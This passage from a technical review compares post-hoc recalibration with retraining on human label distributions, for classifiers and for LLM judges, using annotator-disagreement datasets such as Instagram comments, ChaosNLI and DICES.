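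With a floor of 0.10, for example, retraining would remove about 16% of the error left after recalibration instead of 9%, though the absolute gain would still be 0.007. Bisharat and colleagues treat the order of the steps as the result, not the percentages. They suggest that the lowest score a model could reach from the text alone may be higher still, which would further increase retraining's share.

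The starting point also matters, because the uncorrected majority-trained model was so overconfident that almost any softening of its probabilities would have helped a great deal. It scored 0.294, barely better than the score of about 0.32 for a model that ignores the comment and always gives each level a probability of one third. The 0.32 is an estimate based on the average agreement implied by the researchers' noise floor.

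### Differences that the average hides

After recalibration, the majority-trained and distribution-trained models have similar average scores but still choose different top labels for 19% of comments. The study doesn't report how often two training runs of the same model disagree, so it is unclear how much of the 19% comes from the training target. The disagreements are mostly about whether a comment is mild or moderate. The models differ on whether a comment is severe only 2% of the time.

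Retraining made the model slightly more accurate. Macro-F1, an accuracy-like score that gives the three levels equal weight even though the severe level is rare, was 0.685 for the majority-trained model and 0.696 for the distribution-trained one. The map did not change this difference. On the 487 comments with a severe majority label, however, the recalibrated majority-trained model had a better Brier score, by about 0.006 overall, and did better in six of the ten parts. A platform that cares most about threats would have no clear reason to retrain.

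Neither remedy works well on unanimous comments. Models had errors of 0.32 to 0.34 on these, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 on comments that split three to two. After learning mostly from divided votes, a model rarely predicts anything close to 100%. Only part of this error is unavoidable, because unanimity in a panel of five is partly luck. If 80% of people would call a comment mild, all five annotators will do so about a third of the time, and the correct prediction of 80% mild and 20% moderate then has an error of 0.08, well below what the models scored.

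### Recalibrating with one label per comment

Fitting the map to one label per comment gave a Brier score of 0.146, the same as fitting it to all five labels. Bisharat and colleagues conclude that a platform can calibrate to disagreement "using the single labels it already has". If the platform stored majority labels instead of individual annotators' labels, the Brier score would be closer to the 0.164 in the earlier table.

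In principle, a network can also learn from single labels, but Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's network did much worse when it trained on the same random labels for 50 epochs, probably because it memorised them. A 12-parameter recalibration map cannot memorise thousands of labels, so recalibration is safer when each item has only one label. Bisharat and colleagues did not test this directly, because they did not train a model on single labels.

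### Irony and abuse

Bisharat and colleagues repeated the main steps on the irony labels of EPIC and on ConvAbuse, whose annotators rated abuse in conversations with chatbots on a five-level scale. For these two datasets, they report only the percentage by which the gap between the uncorrected model and the dataset's noise floor closed.

| Dataset | Temperature fitted to majority labels | Map fitted to human distributions | Distribution training as well |
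|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram comments | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| EPIC | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| ConvAbuse | 27% | 22% | 32% |

Temperature scaling accounted for most of the combined improvement on all three datasets, and distribution training added a little. The paper says temperature scaling recovers most of the closable gap everywhere, but on ConvAbuse it closed only 27% of the full gap, and about two thirds remained even with both remedies.

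The map's benefit did not carry over to EPIC, where it added nothing to temperature scaling, or to ConvAbuse, where it did worse. It may have overfitted, since a full Dirichlet map for five classes has 30 parameters. The best correction on ConvAbuse was therefore a temperature fitted to the wrong labels. The natural next step would be to fit the temperature to human distributions, but the paper reports no result for this on these datasets.

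Retraining closed another four percentage points of the gap on EPIC, and five on ConvAbuse, beyond the better of the two corrections. Both figures are averages over five seeds, and results varied by up to four points between seeds, so these gains are less certain than the one on Instagram comments. The earlier comparison of men's and women's labels also supports a small gain on EPIC. The paper does not report results for a distribution-trained model without a correction on either dataset, so it cannot show whether recalibration alone again beats retraining alone.

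### A larger gain on ChaosNLI

Kohli's results on ChaosNLI seem to contradict the cyberbullying results. Temperature scaling reduced KL divergence only from 0.226 to 0.212 for a model trained on majority labels, and from 0.135 to 0.127 for one trained on label distributions. Retraining therefore appears to remove 40% of the KL divergence that remains after recalibration.

Most of that difference may come from the calibration target. Kohli fitted the distribution-trained model's temperature to human distributions but fitted the majority-trained model's temperature to majority labels, which gave a value of about 1.05 and left that model nearly unchanged. If Bisharat and colleagues had made the same comparison, retraining would have appeared to lower the Brier score by 0.045 (from 0.182 to 0.137) instead of 0.007.

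Kohli's study also includes a fairer comparison, using models that learned only from majority labels, with label smoothing, but had their temperatures fitted to human distributions. The best of these reached a KL divergence of 0.161 after temperature scaling. Retraining on human distributions lowered that by a further 0.034, or 21%. On Instagram comments, the corresponding difference in cross-entropy, which equals the difference in KL divergence, was 0.009.

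A more flexible correction might close part of this gap. On ChaosNLI, Tao and colleagues found that a Dirichlet map reduced cross-entropy by 0.023 more than temperature scaling did when both used human distributions, though they tested a different model. The map might also improve the distribution-trained model, so we can't simply subtract 0.023 from 0.034 to get the remaining gap.

Retraining may have helped more on ChaosNLI because disagreement about sentence pairs often comes from an ambiguity visible in the text, which makes it easier to predict. Opinions about an insult may depend more on the annotator. Kohli's model had also trained on several large inference datasets beforehand, which may have helped it recognise ambiguous pairs. The number of annotators does not explain the larger gain. Kohli also trained models on random samples of three annotators per pair, fewer than most of the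 Instagram comments had. Without any correction, these models reached a KL divergence of 0.154, below the 0.161 of the best recalibrated model trained on majority labels.

### Comparisons with a missing result

On the GoEmotions emotion labels, Inoshita and Ueno found that training on distributions made an uncorrected model slightly worse. Their single-layer classifier's Jensen–Shannon divergence from annotators' votes was 0.520 after training on majority labels and 0.535 after training on distributions. Temperature scaling lowered the distribution-trained model's divergence to 0.482 by making its predictions more certain. The majority-trained model's fitted temperature was also below 1, so scaling may well have improved its divergence too, but Inoshita and Ueno don't report that figure. Without it, we can't tell which model would be better after scaling. When panels are small, the measure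 also favours sharp predictions, which puts models trained on softer targets at a disadvantage.

Benito-Santos and Ghajari also compared the remedies on similarity ratings for 7,890 sentence pairs. For the regression model trained on average ratings, they fitted the width of the bell curve that turns its single output into a distribution. They corrected the model trained on individual ratings with temperature scaling. The table shows the earth mover's distance from the annotators' ratings (lower is better) for pairs grouped into three levels of disagreement.

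| Model | Most disagreement | Middle | Least disagreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on average ratings, with fitted bell curves | 0.0481 | 0.0264 | 0.0188 | 0.0311 |
| Trained on individual ratings | 0.0564 | 0.0246 | 0.0216 | 0.0342 |
| Trained on individual ratings, with temperature scaling | 0.0486 | 0.0223 | 0.0178 | 0.0296 |

Distribution training alone had the worst average in the study, slightly worse than a model trained on a different collection of averaged ratings, which scored 0.0335 with fitted bell curves. After temperature scaling, distribution training had the best average. Taken at face value, these results mean that retraining is useful only with recalibration, but that the combination works better than correcting an ordinary model. However, on the pairs with the most disagreement, where supporters of retraining would expect the gain, the corrected distribution-trained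 model was no better than the regression model.

Both corrections also relied on the test pairs' own human ratings, which would not exist for new data. The researchers fitted a separate temperature and curve width for each of 20 groups, defined by the most common rating and the level of disagreement. They suggest predicting the level of disagreement or using one temperature for all pairs, but tested neither.

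This information probably helped the distribution-trained model more. That model's rank correlation with the average human ratings rose from 93.8% to 95.1% after temperature scaling, but a single temperature should hardly change how the pairs rank, because it flattens or sharpens every prediction alike. A temperature that depends on the most common human rating can move a prediction towards the right answer. Adjusting the width of a bell curve can do this much less, since the curve stays centred on the model's original prediction. The difference between 0.0296 and 0.0311 is therefore poor evidence that retraining adds anything.

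The poor result for distribution training alone is no more reliable. That model had no access to the test pairs' ratings, and it was trained with ordinal log loss, which distorts predictions for pairs on which annotators disagree. A fair test would train on the individual ratings with a strictly proper loss, then fit one temperature and one curve width on held-out pairs and apply both to every test pair.

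## Whether a correction can tell which items divide people

A correction can make a model less certain overall without making it less certain about theItems people disagree on. If the model gives a contested item and a clear one the same logits, a correction based only on those logits will treat them the same. On sentence pairs, training on human label distributions makes a model much better at recognising contested items, while temperature scaling hardly helps. The results on comments and posts are less consistent. Knowing which items divide people has also been of limited use in choosing which ones a person should review.

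### The limit on post-hoc methods

Let $z$ be a model's logits for an item, $h$ the item's human label distribution and $g(z)$ the corrected prediction. Let $\bar h(z)$ be the average human distribution over all items with the logits $z$. The expected squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert g(z)-h\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert g(z)-\bar h(z)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h(z)\rVert^2$$

There is no cross term because $g(z)$ is the same for all items with the same logits, and the differences $h-\bar h(z)$ among those items average to zero. A perfect correction outputs $\bar h(z)$, which removes the first term on the right. The last term is the grouping error, the spread of human distributions among items with the same logits. It does not contain $g$, so no correction can reduce it, regardless of its form or the labels used to fit it. Reducing the grouping error requires a model that computes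 different logits.

*Beyond calibration* (2022) distinguished calibration loss from grouping loss in neural networks. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, show that such a split holds for every proper scoring rule. In their example, half the cases have a 90% chance of a "yes" and the other half a 10% chance, but a model predicts 50% for every case. No correction can reduce the resulting squared error of 0.16 in the probability of "yes".

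The limit is less strict in practice, because two texts almost never have exactly the same logits. A sufficiently complicated function could give every text its own distribution, but it would have to memorise the texts and would fail on new ones. A useful correction treats similar logits similarly, so its limit depends on the spread among items with similar logits. On Instagram comments, Bisharat and colleagues found that a more flexible correction did almost no better than their 12-parameter map, which suggests that the logits contained little more usable information.

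### When a correction changes the ranking

With two classes, a single temperature can't even change which items the model is most confident about. If the two logits differ by $d$, the model's confidence after scaling is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-|d|/T}}$$

At every positive temperature, an item with a larger gap between its logits, $|d|$, has higher confidence, so changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking by confidence. Entropy falls as confidence rises, so the ranking by entropy stays the same too.

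In an extreme example, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) treated a language model's stated confidence in its answers to medical questions as a two-class probability and fitted a temperature of about 47.9. This compressed confidences of 50–100% to about 50–62% but kept their order, so the model was no better at choosing which questions to leave unanswered.

With three classes, changing the temperature can change how items rank by confidence. Suppose one item has logits of 6, 5 and 0, and another has logits of 2, 0 and 0. At $T = 1$, the model is 73% confident about the first item and 79% about the second. At $T = 2$, it is 60% confident about the first and 58% about the second. The order changes because, as the temperature rises, the second item's two weak alternatives together gain more probability than the first item's one strong alternative.

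A correction with an offset for each class can change which items a model is most confident about, even with two classes. Suppose a model gives one post a 90% probability of being hateful and another 15%, so it is 90% confident in its label for the first and 85% for the second. Subtracting 1 from the logit for "hateful" lowers the probabilities to 77% and 6%, which makes the model 77% confident about the first post and 94% about the second. This helps if people disagree more about posts the model calls hateful than about the rest. The correction can't separate contested posts from uncontested ones with the same logits.

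### Smoothing, scaling and training on distributions

Kohli tested how much these limits matter on ChaosNLI, using 2,179 sentence pairs for training, 467 for validation and 467 for testing. The model was DeBERTa-v3-base, already trained on several large inference datasets with one label per pair. Kohli then trained it on either majority labels, the distribution of all 100 annotators' labels for each pair, or majority labels with label smoothing.

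Label smoothing is a useful control because it requires no extra annotation. If it worked as well as human distributions, a developer would not need to know how people divided on each pair. The table shows averages over five training runs and, for label smoothing, the share of probability spread evenly over the labels.

| Training target | KL divergence | Soft Brier score | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
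| Majority labels | 0.226 | 0.118 | 0.487 |
| Majority labels, then temperature scaling | 0.212 | 0.113 | 0.491 |
| Label smoothing, 5% | 0.199 | 0.109 | 0.489 |
| Label smoothing, 10% | 0.182 | 0.103 | 0.487 |
| Label smoothing, 20% | 0.175 | 0.098 | 0.483 |
| Label smoothing, 30% | 0.177 | 0.095 | 0.460 |
| Label smoothing, 50% | 0.201 | 0.103 | 0.446 |
| Human distributions | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.643 |

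The best label smoothing improved KL divergence more than half as much as human distributions did, but no amount of smoothing noticeably improved the entropy correlation. Smoothed targets are equally uncertain for every pair, so they contain no information about which pairs divide people. With a larger model, RoBERTa-large, the correlation was 0.353 for majority labels, 0.351 to 0.366 for label smoothing and 0.615 for human distributions. Kohli also repeated the DeBERTa comparison with two other splits of the data. In all nine combinations of split and training run, human distributions beat the best label smoothing on all three measures in the table.

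The comparison with temperature scaling is unfair on KL divergence, because Kohli fitted only the majority-trained model's temperature to majority labels. But a better calibration target would probably not have closed the gap in entropy correlation, since the best smoothed model reached only 0.494 with a temperature fitted to human distributions.

The distribution-trained models had fitted temperatures of 1.16 to 1.26, and scaling barely changed their correlation (0.652 before and 0.654 after, in a separate set of runs). Their higher temperatures don't show that they were more overconfident than the majority-trained model, which had a temperature of 1.05, because the two kinds of temperature were fitted to different labels.

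Kohli did not test a Dirichlet map. For example, if people disagree more about pairs that the model labels "neutral", a map with class offsets could raise the correlation without retraining. It is unknown how much of the gap between 0.49 and 0.64 it would close.

To check whether distribution-trained models score well only because they learned from the same annotators who set the test, Kohli trained on 80 of the 100 annotators and tested against the other 20. Training on human distributions still gave the highest entropy correlation, at 0.577, compared with 0.425 for majority labels and at most 0.417 for the two strengths of smoothing tested. All the figures are lower than in the main experiment, as expected when disagreement is measured from only 20 votes.

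Majority labels can also teach a model something about disagreement if there are enough of them. Without the earlier training on large inference datasets, the correlation was 0.280 for the majority-trained model and 0.497 for the distribution-trained model. Training on the 2,179 human distributions therefore helped about as much as the earlier training on single labels, and the two together worked best.

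### Clear and contested pairs

Kohli also divided the test pairs into thirds by how much people disagreed. The table gives the KL divergence for each third.

| Training target | Least disagreement | Middle | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Label smoothing, 30% | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Label smoothing, 50% | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Human distributions | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

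On the most contested pairs, heavy smoothing did better than training on human distributions, because it pulls every prediction towards an even split and people are split fairly evenly on those pairs. On the clearest pairs, however, its error was more than twice as high as with human distributions. The main benefit of learning from people's actual splits is that the model can be uncertain about contested pairs without becoming too uncertain about clear ones.

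The soft Brier score splits into a reliability term, which a correction can improve, a resolution term and a fixed term. The split gives a rough idea of how much of this benefit a correction could provide. In Kohli's data, the fixed term is 0.247, and subtracting the resolution from it gives the score that would remain if a correction removed all the reliability error.

| Training target | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Remaining error |
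|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.033 | 0.160 | 0.087 |
| Label smoothing, 30% | 0.012 | 0.161 | 0.086 |
| Human distributions | 0.005 | 0.171 | 0.076 |

Training on human distributions lowers the uncorrected soft Brier score by 0.039 and lowers the error that would remain after an ideal correction by 0.011. By this estimate, an ideal correction could provide about 70% of the improvement in this score that retraining provides. The estimate is approximate because Kohli's bins are based on one class at a time, and a correction that used all three probabilities together might do better.

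Resolution and entropy correlation do not measure quite the same thing, although Kohli writes that they do. A model that correctly labels one unanimous pair "entailment" and another "contradiction" has high resolution even if it cannot recognise a contested pair. The smoothed model, for example, has a resolution of 0.161 but shows no improvement in entropy correlation. Much of the resolution probably comes from predicting which label is most popular, so a small rise in resolution can accompany a large improvement in recognising disagreement.

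### How many annotators training needs

Kohli next trained models on random samples of the annotators. The table shows how much of the improvement over majority labels each sample size achieved, where 100% is the improvement with all annotators. DICES-990, the collection of chatbot conversations rated for safety, had at least 58 usable annotators per conversation.

| Annotators per item | ChaosNLI, KL divergence | ChaosNLI, entropy correlation | DICES-990, KL divergence | DICES-990, entropy correlation |
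|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

Labels from three annotators are enough to teach the model that people often disagree, which corrects most of its overconfidence. But they give much less information about any particular item. If people split 70/30 on an item, three votes will be unanimous about a third of the time, and the training target will then be the same as for an item on which everyone agrees.

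On DICES-990, the entropy correlation rose from 0.440 with majority labels to 0.771 with 58 annotators, so the benefit extends beyond sentence pairs. Kohli calls this test exploratory. The test had no label-smoothing control, so softer targets alone might account for much of the improvement in KL divergence.

The number of annotators needed also depends on the size of the training set. Using fewer annotators adds noise without changing what the model would learn from unlimited data. Kohli kept the number of sentence pairs fixed at 2,179, which leaves few items to average out the noise. A developer with the same annotation budget could label more pairs with fewer votes each, but Kohli did not test this. Kohli also chose the best version of each model using 467 validation pairs with all 100 votes. That is 46,700 judgements, compared with 6,537 for training on three votes per pair, so a project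 with only three votes per pair for both training and validation might do worse.

Adding a third of a vote to every label makes a small number of votes more useful. A 2–1–0 split becomes 58%, 33% and 8%, so a label that nobody in a small panel chose still gets some probability. With ten annotators per pair, this reduced KL divergence from 0.150 to 0.137, about the same as with 100 annotators. The entropy correlation rose from 0.594 to 0.617, but the increase was not statistically significant.

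Statistical cleaning made it harder to tell which conversations divide people. Kohli applied the Dawid–Skene model, which assumes that each item has one true label and estimates how reliable each annotator is, to samples of votes from DICES-990. With ten annotators, the entropy of the cleaned labels correlated at only 0.30 with the entropy of the full set of votes, compared with 0.71 for the raw votes in the sample. The method rated people who found a conversation safe as unreliable and labelled most conversations unsafe with near certainty.

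### Recognising disagreement in subjective tasks

In *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025) tested whether models could detect disagreement about emotions, the sentiment of film reviews and hate speech. They compared training on human distributions with methods that need only majority labels, including an ensemble, which averages the predictions of five separately trained models, and dropout, which averages predictions made with random parts of one network switched off. For each method, they also flagged the 40% of items with the most uncertain predictions as contested. The table shows the entropy correlation for each task and the average error rate for flagging.

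| Method | Emotions | Film reviews | Hate speech | Flagging error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.084 | 0.081 | 0.036 | 43.6% |
| Label smoothing | 0.155 | 0.135 | 0.046 | 46.2% |
| Dropout | 0.216 | 0.167 | 0.084 | 43.1% |
| Ensemble | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.073 | 41.2% |
| Human distributions | 0.375 | 0.290 | 0.375 | 37.4% |
| Random guessing | | | | 51.4% |

Models trained on human label distributions did best, but they still misclassified more than a third of the items. Part of this error is unavoidable, since the items had only about three to six annotators on average and the measured disagreement depends partly on who happened to label them. The ensemble did better than a single model trained on majority labels because its members disagree on some items, which provides information that one model's logits lack. The ensemble needs no additional annotation, but it requires training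 and running five models.

The correlations probably exaggerate the advantage of human distributions, because none of the models had temperature scaling. An overconfident model has an entropy close to zero on nearly every item, and softening its predictions can raise this type of correlation without changing the order of the items. The flagging errors depend only on how a model ranks the items, so a temperature could not have changed them on the two tasks with two classes. On those tasks, human distributions still reduced the error modestly, from 41.6% to 37.1% for film reviews and from 44.1% to 37.4% for hate speech.

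Image classifiers trained on single labels are somewhat better at detecting disagreement. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight of them on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a collection of faces with up to ten judgements of each expression. The rank correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. On 33.5% of the faces, all eight models chose the same label although the annotators were not unanimous. Singh and Pakrashi argue that no rule based on confidence could identify these faces, but the 33.5% figure is based only on the models' top labels. Eight models can choose the same label with 60% confidence each, and a confidence threshold would then flag the face.

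### Deciding when to abstain

A system can use uncertainty to abstain, answering only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and leaving the other items to a person. Only the ranking of items by confidence matters here, since one can move the threshold. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that temperature scaling improved calibration but not this ranking. Corrections that also used the model's internal features meaningfully improved the ranking.

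In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024), training on human label distributions made abstention worse. The study used about 52,000 posts, each labelled as hateful or offensive by one to five people. With the threshold set so that 95% of answers matched the majority label, a model trained on majority labels could answer 48% of the posts, while one trained on the distributions could answer only 32%. Temperature scaling didn't change the 48% figure, as the two-class argument predicts.

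The way Khurana and colleagues built the soft labels may explain part of this result. They applied softmax to the number of votes instead of using the share of votes. A single vote for "hateful" and a two-to-one split for "hateful" both become 73% and 27%, while three unanimous votes become 95% and 5%. The model was therefore trained to give uncertain predictions for posts that few people had labelled as well as for posts that divided people. The study is weak evidence against training on actual vote shares.

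Khurana and colleagues proposed a method that leaves the original model unchanged and uses its internal features in a small network that predicts how a crowd would divide. The system abstains if the model's own prediction is too far from the predicted crowd response or, in most versions, if the model is too uncertain. Because the small network uses features as well as logits, the limit on logit-based corrections does not apply to it.

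On 312 test items from ChaosNLI, this raised the share of pairs the system could answer with 90% accuracy from 8% to 36%. The small network had learned from other ChaosNLI items with 100 votes each, while the baseline had used no ChaosNLI labels, so the gain may come partly from seeing similar pairs. For hate speech, the researchers predicted individual annotators' labels and combined them. The method did no better than ordinary confidence on posts like those in the training data, but it usually did better on three other datasets. It is a compromise between recalibration and full retraining, though the study did not compare it with a well-trained distribution model on ChaosNLI.

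### Routing comments to moderators

Bisharat and colleagues found that models' uncertainty was barely related to how much people disagreed about Instagram comments. The rank correlation between the two was 0.117 for their distribution-trained model and 0.116 for an ordinary majority-trained classifier. A Dirichlet map raised the distribution-trained model's correlation only to 0.143. The model's entropy detected contested comments with an area under the ROC curve of 0.54, meaning that it would be higher for a contested comment than for a clear one 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

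Noise explains some of this. In Kohli's DICES-990 data, the entropy of five votes correlated at 0.55 with the entropy of all the votes, so even a perfect model's correlation would be far below 1 when measured against five annotators. It should still be well above 0.12 unless the Instagram comments vary much less than the DICES-990 items in how contested they are. That may well be the case, because the Instagram set contains very few unanimous comments and no ties.

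They then tested whether knowing about disagreement would help a platform decide which comments to send to human moderators. They ranked the comments by the model's confidence or by the annotators' actual disagreement, which a real platform would not know, and sent the top 30% to moderators. On the remaining comments, the model matched the majority label 77.0% of the time with the confidence ranking and 75.0% with the disagreement ranking. Combining the two gave 77.2%, no significant improvement over confidence alone.

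Knowing that a comment is contested does little to show whether the model has mislabeled it, even though the model's error rate was 1.9 times as high on contested comments as on clear ones. This is because about three quarters of the comments were contested by the study's definition, in which no severity level received four of the five votes. If a platform sent moderators 30% of all comments, chosen at random from the contested ones, the error rate on the rest would be only about 6% lower than the rate on all comments.

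The difference was larger when half of the comments were sent to moderators, with 82.8% accuracy for the combined ranking and 79.7% for confidence alone. Bisharat and colleagues caution that this removes the comments whose majority labels are least reliable, so part of the gain comes from an easier test.

These experiments measure whether the model matches the majority label. A platform might instead want to find comments that need several reviewers because moderators are likely to disagree about them. For that purpose, the model's confidence is a poor substitute for a prediction of disagreement. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) trains a model to predict disagreement as a separate task and lets moderators decide how much predicted disagreement should trigger a review.

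Bisharat and colleagues recommend using confidence to choose which comments moderators see, and showing moderators each comment's predicted distribution. They did not test whether this improves moderators' decisions. The distributions might add little on their data, since a model that can barely identify contested comments would predict similar distributions for most comments it rates as equally severe.

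## Whether the findings carry over to large language models used as judges

Many developers now use a large language model to rate text, such as by choosing the better of two chatbot replies or grading how offensive a comment is. This practice is called LLM-as-a-judge. As with small classifiers, a simple correction seems to remove most of the excess error, and retraining can improve the judge further. The evidence is weaker for these judges because the main comparison used votes from another language model instead of people. Corrections also matter more for them because many users of commercial models can see only the outputs and cannot retrain the model.

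### Three ways to get a distribution

A classifier outputs probabilities, but a language model writes text. There are three common ways to get a distribution over ratings from it.

- **Token probabilities.** The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The user takes the probabilities of the allowed answers, such as "A" and "B", and rescales them to add up to 1. Not every provider reveals these probabilities.
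- **Stated percentages.** The user asks the model to write how likely each answer is, or what share of people would give it.
- **Repeated sampling.** The user asks for a rating many times and counts the answers.

If the model answers immediately, repeated sampling at the standard temperature only estimates the token probabilities, so an overconfident model gives nearly the same answer every time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose between two answers with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It chose the first answer in all 200 attempts. For some tasks of this kind, the gap between the top two logits was more than 14. Turning such a gap into a 70/30 split requires a temperature of about 17, but the provider allows at most 2.

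Stated percentages did better than simulated respondents on 100 questions from American opinion surveys. When the researchers had GPT-4o answer as 100 simulated respondents, the total variation distance from the real survey results was 0.46. When they asked it directly for the share of people who would give each answer, the distance was 0.22. Some of the survey results may have been in GPT-4o's training data, so the advantage could be smaller for a new comment.

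### How training affects a judge's confidence

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, a study done largely at Amazon, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning a language model. Supervised fine-tuning uses cross-entropy to train the model to output the correct answer directly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and training reinforces the outputs that end in the correct answer. One task was to label prompts as safe or unsafe, with 500 prompts for training. The table averages the results for three sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

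| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 79.4% | 19.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 4.2% |
| RLVR | 88.5% | 11.3% |

RLVR gave the best accuracy but left the models almost certain of nearly every answer. Its ECE was lower mostly because the models were right more often. The models were already this confident before fine-tuning, when at least 94% of their sampled answers on this task had a probability above 99%. RLVR can only reinforce outputs that the model produces, and hardly any of those outputs were uncertain.

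To find out why, the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another item that led to the opposite label. The model switched its answer at least 92% of the time and was still almost certain of its answer. The probability of the final answer therefore mainly reflects the conclusion of the reasoning. It is a poor indicator of whether that conclusion is right, let alone of how many people would share it.

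The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the supervised models answered without reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning also does not always help. In the open model OLMo-2, Jang and colleagues found that the distance between sampled answers and a requested distribution rose from 0.24 before fine-tuning to 0.32 after the supervised stage, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after RLVR. This is compatible with the result from Yaldiz and colleagues, who trained directly on labels for the task they tested, because OLMo-2's supervised stage teaches a model to follow instructions in general.

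### Retraining a judge on vote shares

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to express doubt if the reward depends on the probability it states. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judge models to write the probability that a person would prefer reply B to reply A. Here a single model predicts how people's preferences split, whereas Halpern and colleagues use sets of reward functions for the same kind of data. Li, Li and colleagues compared two training methods, each with 50,000 votes.

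- **Supervised fine-tuning** used 5,000 pairs of replies with ten votes each. The model learned to write the share of votes for B.
- **Reinforcement learning** used 50,000 pairs with one vote each. If the model states a probability $p$, its reward is $1-(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a vote for B and 0 for a vote for A.

If a share $q$ of people prefer B, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(p-y)^2\right] = 1-(p-q)^2-q(1-q)$$

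The average score is highest at $p=q$. When 70% of people prefer B, a judge that states 70% scores 0.79 on average, and one that states 100% scores 0.70. One vote per pair is enough for the same reason that one random label per item is enough to train a classifier.

The next table compares both methods with temperature scaling of the untrained judge's token probabilities. Squared error uses the share of ten votes on each test pair as its target, and ECE uses the majority label. Consistency is how often the judge prefers the same reply after the two replies swap places.

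| Judge and method | Squared error | ECE | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 | 80% |
| With temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 80% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.097 | 84% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.076 | 0.088 | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, token probabilities | 0.178 | 0.210 | 65% |
| With temperature scaling | 0.117 | 0.153 | 65% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.114 | 0.134 | 83% |
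| Reinforcement learning | 0.089 | 0.102 | 90% |

On Gemma, temperature scaling has the lowest ECE and a lower squared error than supervised fine-tuning, although Li and colleagues write that their methods consistently beat the alternatives on every measure. Temperature scaling achieves 81% of reinforcement learning's reduction in squared error on Gemma and 68% on Qwen. Reinforcement learning's squared error is 9% lower than temperature scaling's on Gemma and 24% lower on Qwen. The results for small classifiers were similar, with most of the gain coming from recalibration.

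Retraining has a clearer advantage in consistency, because temperature scaling cannot remove a judge's bias towards whichever reply comes second. A user who can't retrain could run the judge on each pair in both orders and average the probabilities, which doubles the number of model calls.

The researchers conclude that many pairs with one vote each are a better use of an annotation budget than fewer pairs with ten votes. The main comparison cannot show this on its own, because it changes the training method as well as the data. However, they also ran reinforcement learning on Qwen with the 5,000 ten-vote pairs, and it did worse than with 50,000 single votes. The supervised method may also be at a disadvantage because it trains the model to reproduce the digits of a number. When the target is 0.7, its loss can penalize 0.1 as heavily as 0.6, whereas the squared reward penalizes larger errors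 more.

A more serious weakness is that the votes for training and for the main test came from Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than from people. The model answered as one of seven personas, such as a safety advocate or an everyday user. Simulated respondents gave a poor estimate of real opinion in the survey experiment with GPT-4o, so these vote shares may differ greatly from human ones. The researchers did test their judges on 1,000 pairs that three human experts had each labelled. After reinforcement learning, Gemma agreed with the human majority on 73.2% of them, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. That test used only majority labels and did not include temperature scaling.

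### Calibrating repeated ratings

Sampling several lines of reasoning gives a judge more chances to reach different conclusions. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, leave the model unchanged and fit a small function to its repeated votes. The judge compares two texts $n$ times, giving $a$ votes for A, $b$ for B and $t$ for a tie. Two features summarise the votes:

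$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{a+1}{b+1}, \qquad r = \log\frac{t+1}{n+1}$$

The corrected probabilities of A, B and a tie are proportional to $e^{\beta s}$, $e^{-\beta s}$ and $e^{\eta+\gamma r}$. The parameters $\beta$, $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to a small set of labelled pairs using a strictly proper score for ordered outcomes. The final answer is the one with the lowest expected error, where confusing A with B counts twice as much as confusing either with a tie.

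Suppose $\beta = 2$ and $\eta = \gamma = 1$. Nine votes for A, one for B and two ties become 86% for A, 3% for B and 11% for a tie, so the answer is A. Five votes for A, four for B and three ties become 42% for A, 29% for B and 29% for a tie, and the answer is a tie. Majority vote would choose A in both cases.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12 votes per pair, the method had a lower average error than majority vote on all eight tasks. The error fell from 0.647 to 0.451 on factual accuracy and from 0.527 to 0.497 on Chinese–English translations. Much of the improvement came from correcting how often the judge declared a tie. Compared with the reference labels, majority vote produced too few ties on factual accuracy (about 6% instead of 53%) and too many on the translations (about 49% instead of 18%).

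About 60 to 80 labelled pairs were enough to get most of the benefit. The labels need to come from a similar task, because parameters fitted on one kind of task often worked poorly on another. The wording of the prompt also matters. In a separate test, one model had tie rates of 12%, 21% and 38% under three versions of the same instructions.

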